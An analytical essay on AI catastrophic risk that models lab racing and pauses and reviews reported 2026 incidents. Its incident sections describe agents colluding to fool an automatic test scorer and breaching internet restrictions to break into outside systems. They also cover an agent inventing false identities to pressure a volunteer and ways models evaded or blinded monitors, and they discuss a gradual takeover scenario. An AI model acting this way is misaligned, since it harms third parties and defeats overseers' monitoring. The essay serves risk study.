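Suppose one of three racing laboratories considers arriving a month later. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if all three did so. Delaying alone provides a third of that fall, so the laboratory gains V/3. It loses 0.25 percent from receiving its profits a month later and another 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning the prize, so it slows down only if V is above about 8.3 percent. If a common rule delayed all three, their odds of winning would stay the same and each would get the full benefit. They should then accept the delay whenever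 V is above 0.25 percent, a threshold about 33 times lower than for a laboratory delaying alone.

| | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One stops almost all capability research, the others respond | | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the strength of the competition to make the race last 18 months, so the model doesn't independently explain why companies hurry. The 69-month result is more informative because the common rule makes development take almost four times as long, even though it maximizes only the laboratories' joint profits and gives no weight to the deaths of everyone else.

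When one laboratory holds back, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The resulting reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, companies have less reason to slow down together, but a racing laboratory would still need about seven times as much benefit to justify slowing down as it would under a common rule.

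Making research safer without limiting speed also helps less than one might hope. In Gan's model, if all three laboratories have to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, they respond by racing harder, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and commits them to safety controls and outside audits, but it doesn't limit speed. In his model, it could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but it would leave the incentive to race almost unchanged.

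More competitors make the problem worse in most of these models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new laboratory adds its own computers. If each also adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, which cover up to five laboratories.

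No regulator can impose a common rule across countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign rival that is six months behind, learns from the leader's discoveries and gains safety knowledge half as fast. When both countries develop at full speed, the combined risk in the model is 80 percent. A 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do. The rival's participation seems to add little to a pause of this length, but a leader that pauses alone for longer loses its lead.

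In this setting, domestic rules that limit monthly risk or restrict AI research to older models lower the risk from the leader's own systems but raise the combined risk. Both rules slow the leader near the end of its takeoff, when the rival can catch up and operate a very capable but less well protected system.

An agreement to pause also becomes harder to keep as computing power grows. At the start, a rival that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six, leaving inspectors less time to discover the cheating and the leader less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Safety research that both sides can verify extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32.

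These combined risks all depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7 percent under that assumption, but 79 percent if the second country instead has to go through its own takeoff with less safety knowledge than the first.

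## What the AI incidents and pauses of 2026 show about where danger arises

Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from running existing models and how much from building stronger ones, but the AI incidents of 2026 offer some evidence. In work by OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Anthropic and a British government institute, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) attacked real computer systems that nobody had meant them to touch. None of these incidents caused an irreversible catastrophe, so they can't show directly how one would happen, but they do show at what stage of development things went wrong.

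### One critical attempt, or many smaller failures

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Adler, in a review of the book, describes the central difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first try after it.

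This is close to the one-shot model, except that the critical moment comes when an AI becomes capable enough, which could happen inside a laboratory months before any launch. Getting through that moment once also doesn't guarantee lasting safety, because if laboratories keep building superhuman systems with new methods, each new method has to work on the first try too.

A reviewer for Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The incidents of 2026 mostly concern the period before such a system exists.

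Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive when one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. She imagines a 2040 in which propaganda and fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse.

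Accumulative risk isn't the same as a constant hazard. A society that survives a year at a constant hazard is no weaker afterwards, whereas Kasirzadeh's disruptions leave damage behind. Suppose AI causes five units of damage a year, people repair half of the accumulated damage before the next year's arrives, and collapse becomes possible above eight units. The damage reaches 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 units, so it crosses the threshold in the third year. At half the speed of development, with half as much new damage each year, it never rises above five. But if people can't repair anything, half speed only postpones the crossing from the second year to the fourth. (Kasirzadeh gives no such numbers. These are made up.)

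A decisive catastrophe can also come from a continuing hazard. If any of the powerful models in use might attempt a takeover in any month, the danger would be present every month, even though the catastrophe itself would be sudden.

Different evidence would favor each description. If there is a single critical attempt, earlier failures should all be recoverable, and methods that worked on weaker models should fail on stronger ones. If the hazard is continuing, existing models should behave dangerously even when nobody is launching a new one. If the risk is accumulative, incidents should leave lasting damage that makes later incidents more likely or harder to contain.

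### The stage at which things went wrong

| Stage | Incidents that the laboratories and AISI described |
|---|---|
| Training | From May, agents in OpenAI's training runs reached the internet and exchanged messages against the company's restrictions |
| Testing | Between January and July, Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems in seven of Anthropic's test runs |
| Testing | In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems |
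| Testing | In July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Internal use | None of the incidents above began in ordinary work by employees |
| Public use | None |

OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed some of the agents' forbidden messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and within days the agents were communicating again. They broke into Hugging Face soon afterwards, and OpenAI's security team discovered the activity only on July 19. The model mainly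 responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately helped one another cheat on a test, and about 700 joined the attack. Most often their aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents that found the messages refused to take part.

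Anthropic then searched its own records and found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

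In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident and withdrew much of that defence. It now thinks that the models tended to interpret signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them continue, and that they would do harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers reran part of one incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

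The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models became more capable.

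Nothing similar has turned up in public use, partly because protection there is better. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and controls to the same test made its models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. But the laboratories also searched hardest where they expected trouble. In its second search, Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, and the types of transcript it lists come mainly from tests, training and other internal work.

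These incidents weaken Bostrom's assumption that a finished system is harmless until its developers release it. At OpenAI, a model that nobody planned to launch did the damage during the kind of testing that his pause before launch would presumably involve.

The incidents are less helpful for separating step risk from state risk, because testing has features of both. A laboratory tests every new model, so more steps mean more tests. But the danger comes from running a model that already exists, and it lasts as long as the tests do.

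### Do the incidents fit a single attempt?

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of these incidents as failures from before the gap. All were recoverable, and some support the worry that tests on today's models won't reveal how later ones behave. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, because the company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. A laboratory can add that test now, but it won't be able to make a similar correction if the next surprise comes from a system that people can't stop.

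The incidents also show that laboratories can learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst case, the model involved, Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. This is some reason for optimism, but Anthropic is cautious because the newer models always said they thought, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

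Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes a route to catastrophe with no single critical moment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Her personal view is that within six months, AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company and later governments handed over more work, the agents might become able to seize power. The final takeover would be decisive, but the danger would have grown over many months from models already in use. Stopping the training of new models would slow this process without removing the agents that had started it.

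Cotra thinks the July attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. This is a judgement about how far the behavior has moved, not how likely a takeover is, and the remaining distance may be harder to cover. The agents weren't trying to build a lasting hidden operation, and Greenblatt's summary describes them as only rarely motivated to deceive people. But Cotra mainly worries that future agents could hide better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

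The incidents are weaker evidence for accumulative risk. In AISI's tests, damage built up on a small scale when later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. But people repaired software and tightened security after each discovery, which may have left them better protected than before. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about the resilience of economies, governments and public trust, which none of the investigations measured.

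### Why an incident rate is not a hazard rate

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of its runs. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but the two rates are a poor comparison of how dangerous the tests were, because AISI counted attempts that failed, whereas Anthropic counted successful intrusions. AISI's agents also all had internet access, while Anthropic included every run in which a model might have obtained it.

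The rate also depends on the model. Of the 10 runs AISI counted, 9 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The other five models had none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because agents left messages and materials for one another. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort.

Tests like these also provoke bad behavior, because agents that can't complete a task by permitted means look for others. Before the July attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The two laboratories and AISI had also turned off protections that public users can't turn off.

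Even a perfectly measured incident rate would not be enough to calculate the hazard of an irreversible catastrophe. A simple version of that calculation is

λ = n × q × s,

where n is the number of runs per month, q is the chance of an incident in each run, and s is the chance that an incident leads to a catastrophe. Suppose there are 1,000 runs a month and q is 8 percent, which makes 80 incidents a month. If s is one in a million, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. If s is one in ten thousand, the risk is about 9 percent a year. (These values are invented.)

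We can learn very little about s from the incidents themselves. Even if AISI's ten cases had been independent, the lack of a catastrophe among them would rule out only values of s above 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. More incidents without a catastrophe would lower that limit, but s probably isn't constant. It should rise as agents get better at hiding or resisting shutdown, and fall as people get better at catching them.

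The published cases leave out dozens of others that METR has documented across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, looking at what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. Such investigations would help more than another incident rate, because an incident's cause is a better guide to whether it could happen with a stronger model.

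### What the pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their work. A pause in training stops only the step hazard, while the state hazard continues unless people also stop using existing models.

| Pause | Training of new models | Use of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Two-week stop in some training of its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned run | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
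| Anthropic, from July | Stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models |
| OpenAI, September | Stopped for 11 days | Stopped internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days |

The training in question was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it continued smaller training runs during the August pause to check its safeguards. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, so that this work could restart before other research.

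Anthropic's pause is harder to call a slowdown. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most of the affected training had resumed by the end of August, although some high-risk environments remained closed. Stopping the cybersecurity tests removed a source of danger, but laboratories also use such tests to learn what their models can do, so a long stop would have slowed the growth of safety knowledge.

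Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, before it knew of the break-ins. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating. To see how flawed environments affect a model, researchers trained one on 80 of them. The model attacked simulated systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The company's released models did not do this to the same degree.

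OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed both training and internal use on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. None of these announcements mentioned interrupting public products, so part of the state hazard continued throughout.

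A pause that covers use as well as training avoids most of what makes late pauses harmful in Gan's scenario. If a laboratory can switch off its dangerous model during the pause, any useful safety research makes the pause worthwhile as far as AI risk is concerned. But researchers often need to run the model to study it, and customers may depend on it.

Pauses this short help mainly through the repairs that people make while they last. Suppose training and internal use together carry a hazard of 1 percent a month. Stopping both for 11 days postpones a risk of about 0.4 percentage points, most of which returns when the work resumes. A repair that permanently cut the hazard by a tenth would save as much in under four months, and would go on saving after that. (The figures are again invented.)

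Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. They found ways to reach the internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. By then it was also monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models much more widely, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have caught the July agents' activity more than a day before they reached Hugging Face.

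Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in 2026 had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic found that one of its new kinds of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

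### What survival so far can teach

Every AI release so far has left humanity alive. How reassuring this is depends partly on whether different models share the same flaws.

Suppose a company plans ten releases, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the only danger is a flaw that is in all ten models or in none, and that always causes a catastrophe, the total is only 5 percent. Surviving the first release would then prove the other nine safe, whereas with independent risks each of them would still carry a 5 percent risk. If half of each release's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from the model itself, the total is about 24 percent.

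The incidents suggest that models share flaws. Anthropic found reckless behavior or biased reasoning in several models, and both companies suspect that training that rewarded cheating contributed to their incidents. But a shared flaw may have no serious effect until a model is capable enough to act on it. In that case, one safe release doesn't show that the next will be safe, and the 5 percent figure is based on too optimistic a view of what people have learned.

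Survival can also change an estimate of a continuing hazard. Suppose someone thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent a year, so its expected value is 5 percent. A world with no hazard is certain to survive ten years, while a world with the higher hazard survives with probability e^(−1), or about 37 percent. After ten safe years, the probability that the hazard is 10 percent has therefore fallen from a half to

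0.37/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.27.

The expected hazard is now about 2.7 percent a year. It would be 4 percent after four safe years and about 0.5 percent after thirty. These estimates assume that survival is ordinary evidence, although nobody would be left to observe the alternative. People who think this matters would lower their estimates less as safe years pass.

A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes a constant hazard over ten years, whereas each new AI model is more capable than the last. Suppose instead that the hazard is either zero or has doubled every year, reaching 10 percent in the tenth year and 20 percent in the eleventh. The cumulative hazard over the first ten years is only about 0.2, so even the dangerous world had an 82 percent chance of surviving them. Ten safe years therefore lower the expected hazard for the eleventh year only from 10 percent to 9 percent. If the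 danger begins only when AI crosses a threshold it hasn't reached yet, the safe years don't lower the expected hazard at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has this form, so a long record of safe releases can't refute it. Near misses are more informative than survival, because people can compare them from one generation of models to the next. So far the results are mixed. In Anthropic's simulation, newer models chose harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. But the cheating researchers knew of six months before the July attack typically involved a single agent, while the attack involved hundreds. If a new model misbehaves in 30 percent of opportunities instead of 80 percent, but laboratories give it three times as many opportunities, the number of harmful actions still rises.
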